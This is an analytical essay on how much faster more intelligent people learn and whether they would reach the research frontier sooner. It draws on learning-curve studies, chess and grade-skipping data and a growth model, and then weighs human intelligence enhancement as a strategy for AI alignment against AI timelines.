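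Some students practised a skill a handful of times and others hundreds of times. In one college course, 16% of the practice sequences contained 80% of the answers, so these long sequences largely determined the result. This is a problem because people tend to improve quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line fitted to someone's first five attempts is steep, while one fitted to 300 attempts is nearly flat. Two students who learn at different speeds will both appear to learn slowly if they keep practising long after mastering the skill.

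When Lee and colleagues kept only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated variation in learning rate rose in 18 of the 20 datasets where the comparison was possible, by a median of 118%. They also compared practice sequences of up to ten attempts with longer ones, and the estimated variation was larger in the short sequences in all nine usable datasets, by a median of 233%. The estimated variation in starting level hardly changed in either test, because everyone who practises a skill has a first attempt at it.

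These increases look less dramatic relative to the average learning rate, which was also higher in early practice. For learning speed, proportional differences between students matter most, so we should divide the variation by the average. In the full data, a student one standard deviation above average learned roughly 28% faster than average (0.025 / 0.09). In the short sequences, the figure for the median dataset is about 41%. In four of the nine datasets, the proportional variation was smaller in short sequences than in long ones.

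Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found the true variation. Short sequences have their own bias, because many programs stop giving exercises to students who have mastered a skill, and other students give up. Their results show that the question is still open despite the replications, which used essentially the same model on the same kind of data.

### Minutes

All these studies count attempts, so they leave out how long each attempt takes. If two students both need seven exercises, the model gives them the same learning rate, even if one finishes in 14 minutes and the other in 28.

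Koedinger and colleagues tried replacing the number of attempts with the calendar time since the student first met the skill, but that version of their model gave the best fit in only one of 20 datasets. The result shows that practice improves performance more reliably than the passing of weeks does. It doesn't show whether some students get through their practice more quickly, because calendar time includes nights, weekends and time spent on other subjects.

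More intelligent people probably learn faster. Intelligence tests measure several broad abilities, including processing speed, the efficiency of basic mental operations. Researchers' training is also measured in years, so someone who absorbs a paper in half the time learns twice as fast from papers, even if she learns no more from each one.

### Studies that measure ability

None of the software studies gave the students an IQ test. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of general chemistry at American two-year colleges, came closest. It used more than 612,000 student interactions with an online course. Students who were better prepared in mathematics started with more knowledge of the mathematical topics, but students' learning rates were almost unrelated to their preparation. Mathematical preparation partly reflects general intelligence, so this is indirect evidence against a large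 effect of intelligence on the gain per attempt. The objection about the initial lesson may apply here too.

By contrast, studies of job training do measure intelligence, and they find that more intelligent trainees do better. A well-known 1998 review by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general intelligence and performance in training programmes at 0.56. Trainees one standard deviation above average in intelligence therefore did, on average, 0.56 standard deviations better than the average trainee. The figure includes corrections for imprecise tests and for employers having already turned away weaker applicants. Other researchers have since argued that such corrections are often too large, but few doubt that the relationship is real.

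Trainees on the same course usually spend about the same time on it. A more intelligent trainee may score higher at the end because she knew more at the start, gained more from each exercise, or did more exercises in the time available. The correlation therefore supports the view that intelligent people learn more in a fixed period, but doesn't show how. It also can't be converted into a value of a, because we don't know how many extra weeks a weaker trainee would have needed to reach the same score.

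The psychologist John Carroll proposed in 1963 that aptitude for a task is the amount of time a person needs to learn it. Benjamin Bloom later suggested that most students would come to learn at very similar rates if they were taught well, though Koedinger and colleagues note that he gave no evidence for this. According to Simpson and colleagues, the first analyses of how much learning rates differ, which Arlin published in 1984, found substantial differences between students. These differences don't necessarily contradict the software studies, since students who need the same number of attempts can still need very different amounts of time.

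How long people remember also matters. Christopher Zerr and colleagues reported in 2018 that adults who learned foreign word pairs more quickly also remembered them better later, despite spending less time studying them. People who forget less have less to relearn, so over several years of training they could learn faster than any single session would suggest.

### Chess

Chess players train for years, and their ratings measure their skill objectively. *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development* (Vaci, Edelsbrunner and Stern, 2019) followed players over their careers and found that intelligence and practice both helped, and that more intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice. This is the most direct evidence that intelligence increases the gain from practice in a skill that takes as long to learn as a research field.

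But the sample was small, only 90 players from Austria, according to ChessBase's *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?*. The players also chose how much to practise. Someone who improves quickly has more reason to continue and to study hard between tournaments, so some of the apparent effect of intelligence may come from unrecorded study.

Playing chess is less likely to have made the players more intelligent. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, reviewed research on chess, music and memory training. Chess players scored about half a standard deviation higher than other people on cognitive tests, and stronger players scored higher than weaker ones. Children who received chess lessons also did better on these tests than children who received nothing. But the one study that compared chess with another activity found a difference of only 0.1 standard deviations.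 Similar comparisons for music lessons and memory training found differences of 0.03 and 0.05. So clever people seem to take up chess and do well at it, and mental exercise looks like a poor way of raising general intelligence.

More intelligent chess players gain more from practice, but students using software gain about equally, possibly because the software spares them some of the thinking. Its designers have already divided the subject into small skills, chosen exercises for each, and written an explanation of every mistake. A chess player has to work out why she lost and what to study next. In The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner*, Koedinger says that students probably learn at different rates when they work with pencil and paper. He suggests that some are better at checking their own work and looking for help.

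Another possibility is that small differences accumulate. If each skill depends on the ones before it, a student who understands each one slightly better will find the next one easier. Over several years she would pull further ahead, even though any one set of ten exercises would show little difference. Lee and colleagues mention this as an interpretation that fits both their results and the original ones.

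### Skipping a grade

If able students can learn faster than schools teach, letting them move ahead should get them into research sooner. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *When Less Is More*, tested this with a long-running study of 3,467 Americans who had scored in roughly the top 1% in mathematics by age 13. They matched 363 who later skipped at least one grade with 657 who did not. Matched students were of the same sex, had skipped the same number of grades before the study began, and had similar test scores, interests and family backgrounds.

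| Outcome | Grade skippers who reached it | Matched students who reached it | Median age, skippers | Median age, matched students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate of any kind, including medicine and law | 32.0% | 20.1% | 26.3 | 27.1 |
| PhD in science, engineering or mathematics | 16.3% | 7.9% | 26.2 | 27.8 |
| First publication in these fields | 20.9% | 13.4% | 25.6 | 27.1 |
| First patent | 8.5% | 5.2% | 34.6 | 35.4 |

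The grade skippers finished their scientific PhDs 1.6 years earlier and published 1.5 years earlier. They were also about twice as likely to earn such a PhD, although this difference came entirely from the men. Among women, 3.4% of the skippers and 3.9% of the others earned one.

Both groups had similar test scores, so the comparison measures the effect of letting very able students go faster, not the effect of intelligence. If skipping caused the difference, the students who didn't skip spent some of their school years learning nothing they needed for research. But a student can skip a grade successfully either because she learns quickly or because she already knows most of what it covers, and we can't tell from the study which it was.

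Skipping may not have caused the whole difference. Most of the skippers missed only one grade, yet they were about a year and a half ahead. They may have taken other shortcuts too, or been more ambitious to begin with. The study matched students on test scores and stated interests, but not on determination or on whether their parents pressed the school to make an exception. Park and colleagues calculate that a hidden trait that also affected later success could account for their statistically significant results even if it raised the odds of skipping a grade by only about 11% to 34%, depending on the result. They accept that such traits could explain all of the effects and call the findings "highly suggestive".

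Another weakness of the age comparison is that it includes only people who reached each outcome. If some students did a PhD only because they had skipped a grade, the PhD holders who skipped a grade are somewhat different kinds of people from those who didn't.

The study recruited three groups with increasingly strict entry requirements, which allows a rough comparison between levels of ability.

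| Recruited | Minimum level for age | Skippers with a scientific PhD | Median age at first publication, skippers | Median age at first publication, matched students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1974 | Top 1% | 10.1% | 25.2 | 28.0 |
| 1976–1979 | Top 0.5% | 18.1% | 25.5 | 27.2 |
| 1980–1983 | Top 0.01% | 29.4% | 25.8 | 26.1 |

The advantage from skipping shrank from 2.8 years to 0.3. Park and colleagues suggest that later students had other ways to move ahead, such as taking college courses while still at school. By the 1980s, the matched students had used about three such options on average, only one fewer than the skippers.

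The grade skippers in the most selective group were almost three times as likely to earn a scientific PhD as those in the least selective one, but they didn't publish any earlier. If *a* increased steeply with ability, we would expect students from the top 0.01% to start publishing well before students from the top 1%. But only about 25 skippers per group published at all, and the groups were recruited up to a decade apart, during which the distance to the frontier may have grown. A doctoral programme also takes several years, even for a student who could master the material in one. So the similar ages at first publication may reflect how universities organize training more than how quickly the most able people can learn.

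### From school subjects to research

Most of this evidence concerns material that teachers already know how to teach. Near the frontier there are no graded exercises, the explanations may be poor or wrong, and newcomers have to decide which papers are worth reading. If good software makes learners more alike by providing structure, they should differ more without it. The small variation that Koedinger and colleagues found therefore probably underestimates the variation among researchers, though we can't tell by how much.

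The software data are even weaker evidence about the hardest material people can master. The students practised fractions, geometry, algebra and statistics, but not calculus. They had reached the right age for the course or met its entry requirements, and mastery meant 80% accuracy on one narrow skill at a time. Koedinger and colleagues go beyond these results when they argue that anyone with good teaching who does enough practice will master advanced calculus.

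Skycak says many of his students reached a point, often in calculus or beyond, where more practice with good feedback helped much less. He contrasts them with a boy he tutored for an hour a week, who did about 400 calculus problems in a year and got the top mark in a university-level exam in eighth grade. Students in Skycak's accelerated class had a lesson every school day, did about 4,000 problems each, and averaged 3.6 out of 5 in the same exam. The boy had spent the previous three years talking about mathematics with Skycak every week, so we can't fully separate a head start from a faster rate of learning. A tenfold difference in the number of problems would be hard to explain by a head start alone, but Skycak chose this boy as an extreme case.

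To estimate a from any of these results, we have to guess how closely learning speed follows intelligence. Suppose a student one standard deviation above average in learning rate gains 28% to 41% more per attempt, as in the data Lee and colleagues analysed, and that learning rate has a correlation of 0.5 with IQ. Each extra 15 points of IQ would then add 14% to 20% of the average person's rate. If a typical researcher has an IQ of 130, a newcomer with an IQ of 160 would have an a of about 1.2 to 1.3. This figure would be higher if the newcomer also spent less time on each attempt or learned more from explanations.

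This calculation assumes that the relationship stays linear up to an IQ of 160, where there are very few people to study. There is nobody to study beyond the present human range, which is where the proposal to create people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" would take us. Within that range, we could get a better estimate by following new doctoral students. We would need to test their ability and what they already know about their field, record how many hours they study, and note when each of them first answers a research question they found themselves.

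## Would more intelligent researchers reach the frontier sooner?

A newcomer who learns 25% faster than a typical researcher could finish the same training in a fifth less time. She could also train for just as long and learn 25% more, in which case she would start research at the same age as everyone else and her whole advantage would be broader knowledge. A small model shows when each choice makes sense.

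### Start sooner or learn more

The model is only an illustration. It takes Jones's relation between training, breadth and distance, and adds learning speed, a. Training now lasts

E = bD/a

years. Let T be the number of years a person has for training and research together, so that T − bD/a years remain for research. As in Jones's growth model, her output per year is proportional to b^β, where β is the benefit of breadth. Her lifetime output is therefore

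b^β × (T − bD/a).

Suppose she considers training for 1% longer. She would become 1% broader, which would raise her yearly output by β percent. She would also lose E/100 years of research out of the T − E she has. More training pays until the gain and the loss are equal, so β = E/(T − E), which gives

E = βT/(1 + β).

Fast and slow learners should train for the same number of years. A fast learner picks up more in an extra year of study, but she also picked up more in every year before it. Going from ten years of training to eleven therefore broadens anyone's knowledge by 10%, and it takes up the same share of everyone's remaining research years.

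Let T be 50 years, from age 15 to 65, and let β be 0.5, as in the earlier growth examples. The best training time is 25/1.5 = 16.7 years, so research starts at nearly 32. This is close to Jones's estimate of 31 for the year 2000, but nobody has measured β, so the match isn't evidence for the model. Someone with a = 1.25 also starts at nearly 32, but her knowledge is 25% broader than that of someone with a = 1, and she produces 12% more over her life, because 1.25^0.5 = 1.12. If β were 0.25, both would train for ten years and she would produce only 6% more.

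Now suppose everyone in the field has to master a fixed syllabus, and extra breadth beyond it is useless. With b = 1 and D = 16.7 years, a typical researcher still starts at nearly 32. The faster learner needs 13.3 years to master the syllabus, so she starts 3.3 years earlier and has 36.7 years for research instead of 33.3, which is 10% more.

| Learning speed, a | Starting age, free choice of breadth | Lifetime output, free choice | Starting age, fixed syllabus | Lifetime output, fixed syllabus |
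|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 100 | 32 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 32 | 112 | 28 | 110 |
| 2 | 32 | 141 | 23 | 125 |
| 4 | 32 | 200 | 19 | 138 |
| Instant | Not defined | No limit | 15 | 150 |

Learning 1% faster adds about 0.5% to output in both cases, so which case applies hardly matters for small differences in speed. It matters a lot for large ones. With a fixed syllabus, even someone who learned everything instantly would gain only the 16.7 years she would have spent in training, enough for 50% more research.

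These figures count every year of research equally, which probably understates the benefit of starting early. Jones estimates that starting 8.3 years later reduced innovators' lifetime output by about 30%. At that rate, starting 3.3 years earlier would restore about 12% of the original output. Because innovators now produce only 70% of that output, the gain under a fixed syllabus would be about 17% (12/70) instead of 10%.

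### Which fields have a fixed syllabus?

A fixed syllabus fits problems that people can't make progress on until they know certain things. Someone who wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990 had to know the theory of elliptic curves, and learning half of it would not have got her halfway to a proof. Much of theoretical physics is probably similar.

The assumption that researchers freely choose their breadth fits fields where someone with narrow knowledge can contribute to a team and someone with broad knowledge can do more alone. Most invention seems to be like this. Inventors get their first patent at about 29 in nearly every field, while team sizes vary twofold, as we would expect if people adjust how broadly they study rather than how long. This is weak support, because Jones compared a narrow range of ages. Free choice would also explain why the most able grade skippers in Park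 and colleagues' study published no earlier than the less able ones. Perhaps they used their speed to learn more. But the study didn't measure breadth, and doctoral programmes that take the same time for everyone would produce the same result.

Most real fields have a compulsory core, beyond which researchers choose what to learn. Suppose the core takes a typical researcher five years. With the other numbers unchanged, she should spend 15 more years on breadth and start research at 35. Someone who learns 25% faster finishes the core in four years and spends slightly more than 15 on breadth. She starts research only eight months earlier, but she learns 28% more of the optional material and produces 16% more.

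### Five things that have to be true

The argument that more intelligent researchers would get to the frontier sooner, and contribute more as a result, combines several claims:

1. Most of the delay before people start research is time they spend learning.
2. More intelligent people learn faster.
3. Universities and employers let fast learners move on early.
4. Fast learners put the time they save into research.
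5. The frontier doesn't recede as fast as learning speeds up.

Evidence from the world wars suggests that people can't easily skip training, but some of the delay is waiting for posts and grants. If half of the 16.7 years were waiting, someone who learns a fixed syllabus 25% faster would save only 1.7 years and gain 5% instead of 10%. Waiting reduces the advantage less when people can choose how broadly to study. It shortens everyone's career, but the faster learner still learns 25% more in whatever time she spends studying and still produces 12% more than the others.

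The value of 1.25 is based on a guess that a newcomer with an IQ of 160 learns 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as a researcher with an IQ of 130. That guess could easily be wrong. Taken at face value, the software studies are consistent with a figure as low as 1.1, which would make the gain about 5% in both versions of the model.

In 1946, the psychologist Sidney Pressey proposed what Park and colleagues call the time-saving theory, which concerns whether institutions let fast learners finish training early and what those people then do. He thought that people are in their prime in early adulthood, when they are healthy, quick and curious, and that future scientists spend too much of that time in training. If they skipped ahead at school, they would have more of their prime left for research.

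The grade skippers' careers fit this theory fairly well. They started publishing earlier than the matched students, and had more total citations by age 50 and more highly cited publications. As before, they may simply have been more ambitious. The theory also predicts that people will use some of the time they save for more education, which is the best choice in the model when people can choose their breadth. The skippers were about twice as likely as the matched students to earn a scientific PhD.

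Not everyone puts the time into research. The women in the study, for example, were more likely than the men to take advanced degrees in medicine or law. Park and colleagues also mention that family, other responsibilities and a preference for shorter hours compete with research in early adulthood. People who learn fast also have more options outside research, many of which pay better.

Institutions can also waste much more ability than they do by making people sit through a year of school they don't need. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers. Those from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than equally talented competitors from rich countries. In the model with free choice of breadth, someone would have to learn 2.3 times as fast to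 make up for a 34% loss of output. Helping the very able people who already exist may be the quicker way to get more of them to the frontier.

### If everyone learned faster

A single fast learner doesn't noticeably move the frontier. But if all researchers learned 25% faster, they would make more discoveries, so their successors would have more to learn.

Jones's growth equation has no term for learning speed, so a one-time increase in that speed can't change the long-run growth rate, though it can change the level of output. In the earlier example with δ = 1, the economy grows by 1.5% a year. When researchers begin to learn 25% faster, they can acquire 25% more breadth for the same money, each contributes 12% more, and growth rises to about 1.7%. But as productivity climbs above its old path, each further 1% increase in productivity takes more research, and growth gradually returns to 1.5%.

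To find how far ahead the economy ends up, note that learning speed multiplies breadth by a, and so multiplies each researcher's contribution by a^β. Growth is back at its old rate once productivity is higher by a factor of

a^(β / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))).

With the example's values, the exponent is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so productivity ends up 25% higher than it would have been. That eventually puts the economy about 15 years ahead, but it takes about 90 years to gain half of that lead.

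The distance to the frontier also ends up 25% longer than it would have been. A newcomer who wanted the same breadth as her predecessors would then need as many years as if nobody had learned faster. The added distance can therefore cancel the gain from faster learning, but only after a century or two, and only if nearly everyone learns faster. If only one researcher in a hundred does, they barely move the frontier and keep almost all of their advantage.

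In one version of Jones's model, faster learning raises growth permanently. When study takes T = α ln(bD) years, a lower α means that every doubling of knowledge takes less time to learn. If α falls from 5 to 4, a doubling takes 2.8 years instead of 3.5, and in the special case where breadth stays constant, growth rises from 1.15% to 1.21% a year because researchers save time again with each doubling. But faster learning could instead have the same effect as dividing the amount to learn by a, so that training takes α ln(bD/a) years. Then every researcher saves the same 1.1 years however much knowledge grows, and long-run growth stays the same. We don't know which of these is more realistic, and the difference between 1.15% and 1.21% is small in any case.

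### What learning speed leaves out

The analysis so far assumes that intelligence only makes people learn faster. It could also reduce how much they have to learn. A very able mathematician may work out a result when she needs it, while others have to look it up and study it. If she needed 20% less background, that would help as much as learning 25% faster, since 1/0.8 = 1.25. If she also learned 25% faster, her expertise would be 56% broader after the same training, and she would produce 25% more.

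Some people may also understand things that others never could, however long they studied. The model leaves this out, because it assumes that everyone reaches the frontier eventually. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that some problems may be too hard for even the best scientists alive. An abler researcher would have some chance of solving such a problem when the rest had none, so her advantage couldn't be measured as a 10% or 12% gain in productivity.

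Some evidence suggests that differences in ability matter even at the top. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report that among people in the top 1% of ability, those in the top quarter are much more likely than those in the bottom quarter to earn a doctorate, publish research or secure a patent. The pattern was similar among people with the same level of education from universities of similar quality, so better degrees don't explain it. Faster learning might still explain it, since two people with the same degree can know very different amounts. A higher chance of publishing also doesn't show that someone can solve a problem that nobody else can.

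A very able person can also make a field easier for everyone else to learn. James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory of electromagnetism in 20 equations in 1865, and in the 1880s Oliver Heaviside rewrote its core as the four equations students learn today. If a simplification cuts what students must learn to reach the frontier by 20%, it saves each of them as much time as learning 25% faster would. Good teaching can have a similar effect, and Jones mentions teachers' pay and curriculum design as ways to pass on knowledge more quickly. But very able people can also make a field harder to learn by producing work that hardly anyone else can follow.

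### A perfect memory or better reasoning?

Two hypothetical researchers, Ruth and Ines, work in a field with a fixed syllabus. Ruth never forgets anything she reads and learns twice as fast as a typical researcher, but she reasons no better. Ines learns at the normal speed but is much better at thinking about what she has learned.

Ruth reaches the frontier at 23, and Ines reaches it at nearly 32, like everyone else. Suppose they both work on a famous problem. Ruth, like a typical expert, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving it in any given year, and Ines's chance is ten times as high (an arbitrary factor). Over a career, a typical expert has a 3.3% chance of solving it. Ruth has 25% more years to try, which gives her a 4.1% chance. Ines has a 28% chance. Even if Ruth had known the whole field at 15 and worked on the problem for 50 years, her chance would have been only 4.9%.

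Ruth does better on problems that need a fact from another field, as when an AI model used tools from algebraic number theory to disprove Erdős's conjecture. If she were free to choose how broadly to study, she could learn twice as much material as Ines and would be more likely to have come across such a tool. Ines could ask a colleague, but she would have to know what to ask for.

People who reason well also tend to remember well, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence, so raising it would probably give a researcher some of both Ruth's and Ines's advantages. Researchers may also be able to get some of these advantages from AI models. A researcher with an AI model already has something close to Ruth's memory for published facts, although looking up a fact isn't the same as understanding it. AI models are also getting good at reasoning, as Claude's solution to Donald Knuth's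 combinatorics problem suggests, so they may come to provide Ines's advantage too.

The people who want to raise human intelligence for the sake of AI alignment are hoping for someone like Ines. *If Anyone Builds It* compares today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who could not tell whether they knew how to make gold or only felt that they did. It contrasts them with Einstein, who arrived at general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. It suggests that people somewhat beyond Einstein's level might stop expecting an idea to work when it doesn't. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, 2025; HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) argues that this would matter more in alignment than in most fields, where people can try things and learn from their failures. If the first badly built superhuman AI kills everyone,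 nobody can learn from it, so researchers would have to find the right answer by thinking.

Neither argument depends on learning speed, and a rough calculation suggests that faster learning couldn't support either one. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a target of many people seven standard deviations above average (an IQ of 205), a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. If each 15 points adds 14% to 20% of the average person's learning speed, as guessed earlier, such a person would learn about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as a researcher with an IQ of 130. With free choice of breadth and β = 0.5, she would produce 24% to 31% more. This estimate assumes that the gain per 15 points stays the same far above the level of anyone ever tested. An organization could get about as much extra work by increasing its number of ordinary researchers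 by a third. So enhancement on this scale would be worthwhile only if it did something besides speed up learning.

### Twenty years of growing up

Faster learning also saves the least time where the frontier is near, as it may be in alignment. If a newcomer can do useful work five years after leaving school, at 23, someone who learns 25% faster can do it a year sooner, at 22. But if her intelligence can be raised only when she is an embryo, she will first need about two decades to grow up.

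The distance to the frontier grows by about 13% per decade, according to the very rough earlier estimate from patents. By the time a child born now turned 15 and began serious training, the distance would have grown by 20%. This growth would cancel most of her 25% advantage over people who start today, but not her advantage over others her age. In a field as young as alignment, the distance could grow much faster.

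No one can use strong genetic enhancement yet, because the technique doesn't exist. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a supporter guesses that $200 million to $1 billion of research could make it technically possible within five or ten years. If so, the first enhanced researchers would start work in the 2050s. A more sceptical commenter expects regulators to allow larger changes only after a lightly modified generation has reached adulthood in good health. The commenter's "wild guess" is that this would take about 50 years.

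Many forecasts put very powerful AI much earlier. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord gave 2038 as his median for AI that could take over the world or at least double the speed of scientific progress. He stressed how uncertain this was. A child born in 2026 would be about 12 by then. A commenter on *New cause area*, a post that asks philanthropists to fund enhancement, estimates that such a child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. The commenter concludes that enhancement is at best a secondary strategy or a hedge, and that working directly on alignment makes more sense.

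In *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if AI of this kind arrived within 15 years, but thinks we shouldn't be confident that it will. One reason is that AI models seem to have got most of their abilities by copying what humans had already worked out, and still lag well behind people at forming new concepts. This argument has become harder to defend since October 2026, when at least one of OpenAI's proofs was found to rely on a construction that a leading expert considered completely new.

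The other reason applies even if AI could arrive soon. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that dangerous AI arrives, and that some plan would make the world safe after 50 years. The chance of lasting that long is 0.95^50, or about 8%, compared with 0.95^40, or about 13%, if the plan took 40 years. Finishing a decade sooner would therefore reduce the risk by about 5 percentage points. With a 10% chance each year, it would reduce the risk by about 1 point. *The benefit of intervening sooner* (tsvibt, 2022) gives the rule of thumb that bringing such a plan forward by n years reduces the risk by roughly n/3 to n/2 percentage points.

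The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the plan is certain to work. If enhanced researchers had a one in five chance of solving the problem, the 5 points would shrink to 1. Faster learning also matters little here. At a risk of 5% a year, if the plan would otherwise succeed in year 30, finishing one year sooner prevents about 1.1 points of risk, even if success is certain. Starting the whole programme ten years sooner would prevent much more.

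Enhancing adults' intelligence would avoid the wait for children to grow up. If the adults were already alignment researchers, it would also avoid most of the training, so the benefit would come only from better reasoning. Benson-Tilsen says that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be worth joining, but doubts that a smaller one would be any faster than starting with embryos. Scientists can already learn which genes are associated with higher intelligence by studying living people. They have no such data on how to change an adult brain, so they would have to run one experiment after another, and each could take months or years. Adult brains have also lost much of the flexibility of children's brains. Even a treatment that worked might take years to reach its full effect, because the person would need time to develop new ways of thinking.

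### Smarter people on both sides

The model assumes that people who save time put it into research. For alignment, it also matters which research they do. Enhancement would help wherever progress depends on hard ideas, including in building more powerful AI. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's collection of reasons why enhancement might make things worse, discusses this at length. The worry is greatest for exploratory AI research that needs only good ideas and ordinary computers, because governments can detect a large data centre much more easily than this kind of research. Laws and treaties may depend more on persuading people than on having ideas, so enhancement might speed them up less.

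Suppose that at today's pace dangerous AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. If enhancing human intelligence doubled the speed of both, they would be 10 and 20 years away, and the solution would still come too late. To help, enhancement has to speed up alignment more than it speeds up AI. That could happen if alignment depends more on rare insight than AI development does, as advocates of enhancement believe. But a solution may require some of the advances that make AI dangerous, in which case it would be unlikely to come first.

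Another objection in the same discussion comes from someone who estimates their own IQ at 145. Millions of people are at least that intelligent, but almost none of them, including the very best mathematicians, work on reducing the risks of AI, so perhaps more intelligent people aren't much better at choosing what to work on. One reply is that this kind of judgement depends on several traits, most of them unrelated to IQ, and that people who have the other traits would still achieve more with a higher IQ. If so, an enhancement programme would have to be large, because only a small share of participants would have those traits.

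tsvibt answers the general worry with a reversal test. If raising intelligence would increase the danger from AI, then lowering it ought to reduce the danger, and that seems absurd. It isn't obviously absurd, though. If AI research depends on hard ideas more than regulation does, a less intelligent population might well build dangerous AI later and have more time to agree on rules for it. tsvibt also suggests that more intelligent AI developers would find it easier to see that what they were building was dangerous, and that if many obviously abler people warned against it, the others would find it harder to carry on. But intelligent people are also good at finding reasons to believe what suits them, as tsvibt admits.

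If governments had first stopped the development of more powerful AI, alignment researchers in the example would have the 40 years they need, or the 20 they need with enhancement, and a child who took two decades to grow up could still do so in time to help. This is why *If Anyone Builds It* argues that enhancement is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032 and can't run alongside a race to build AI. Exploratory research would be the hardest part of AI development to stop, and enhanced people would speed it up more than any other part.
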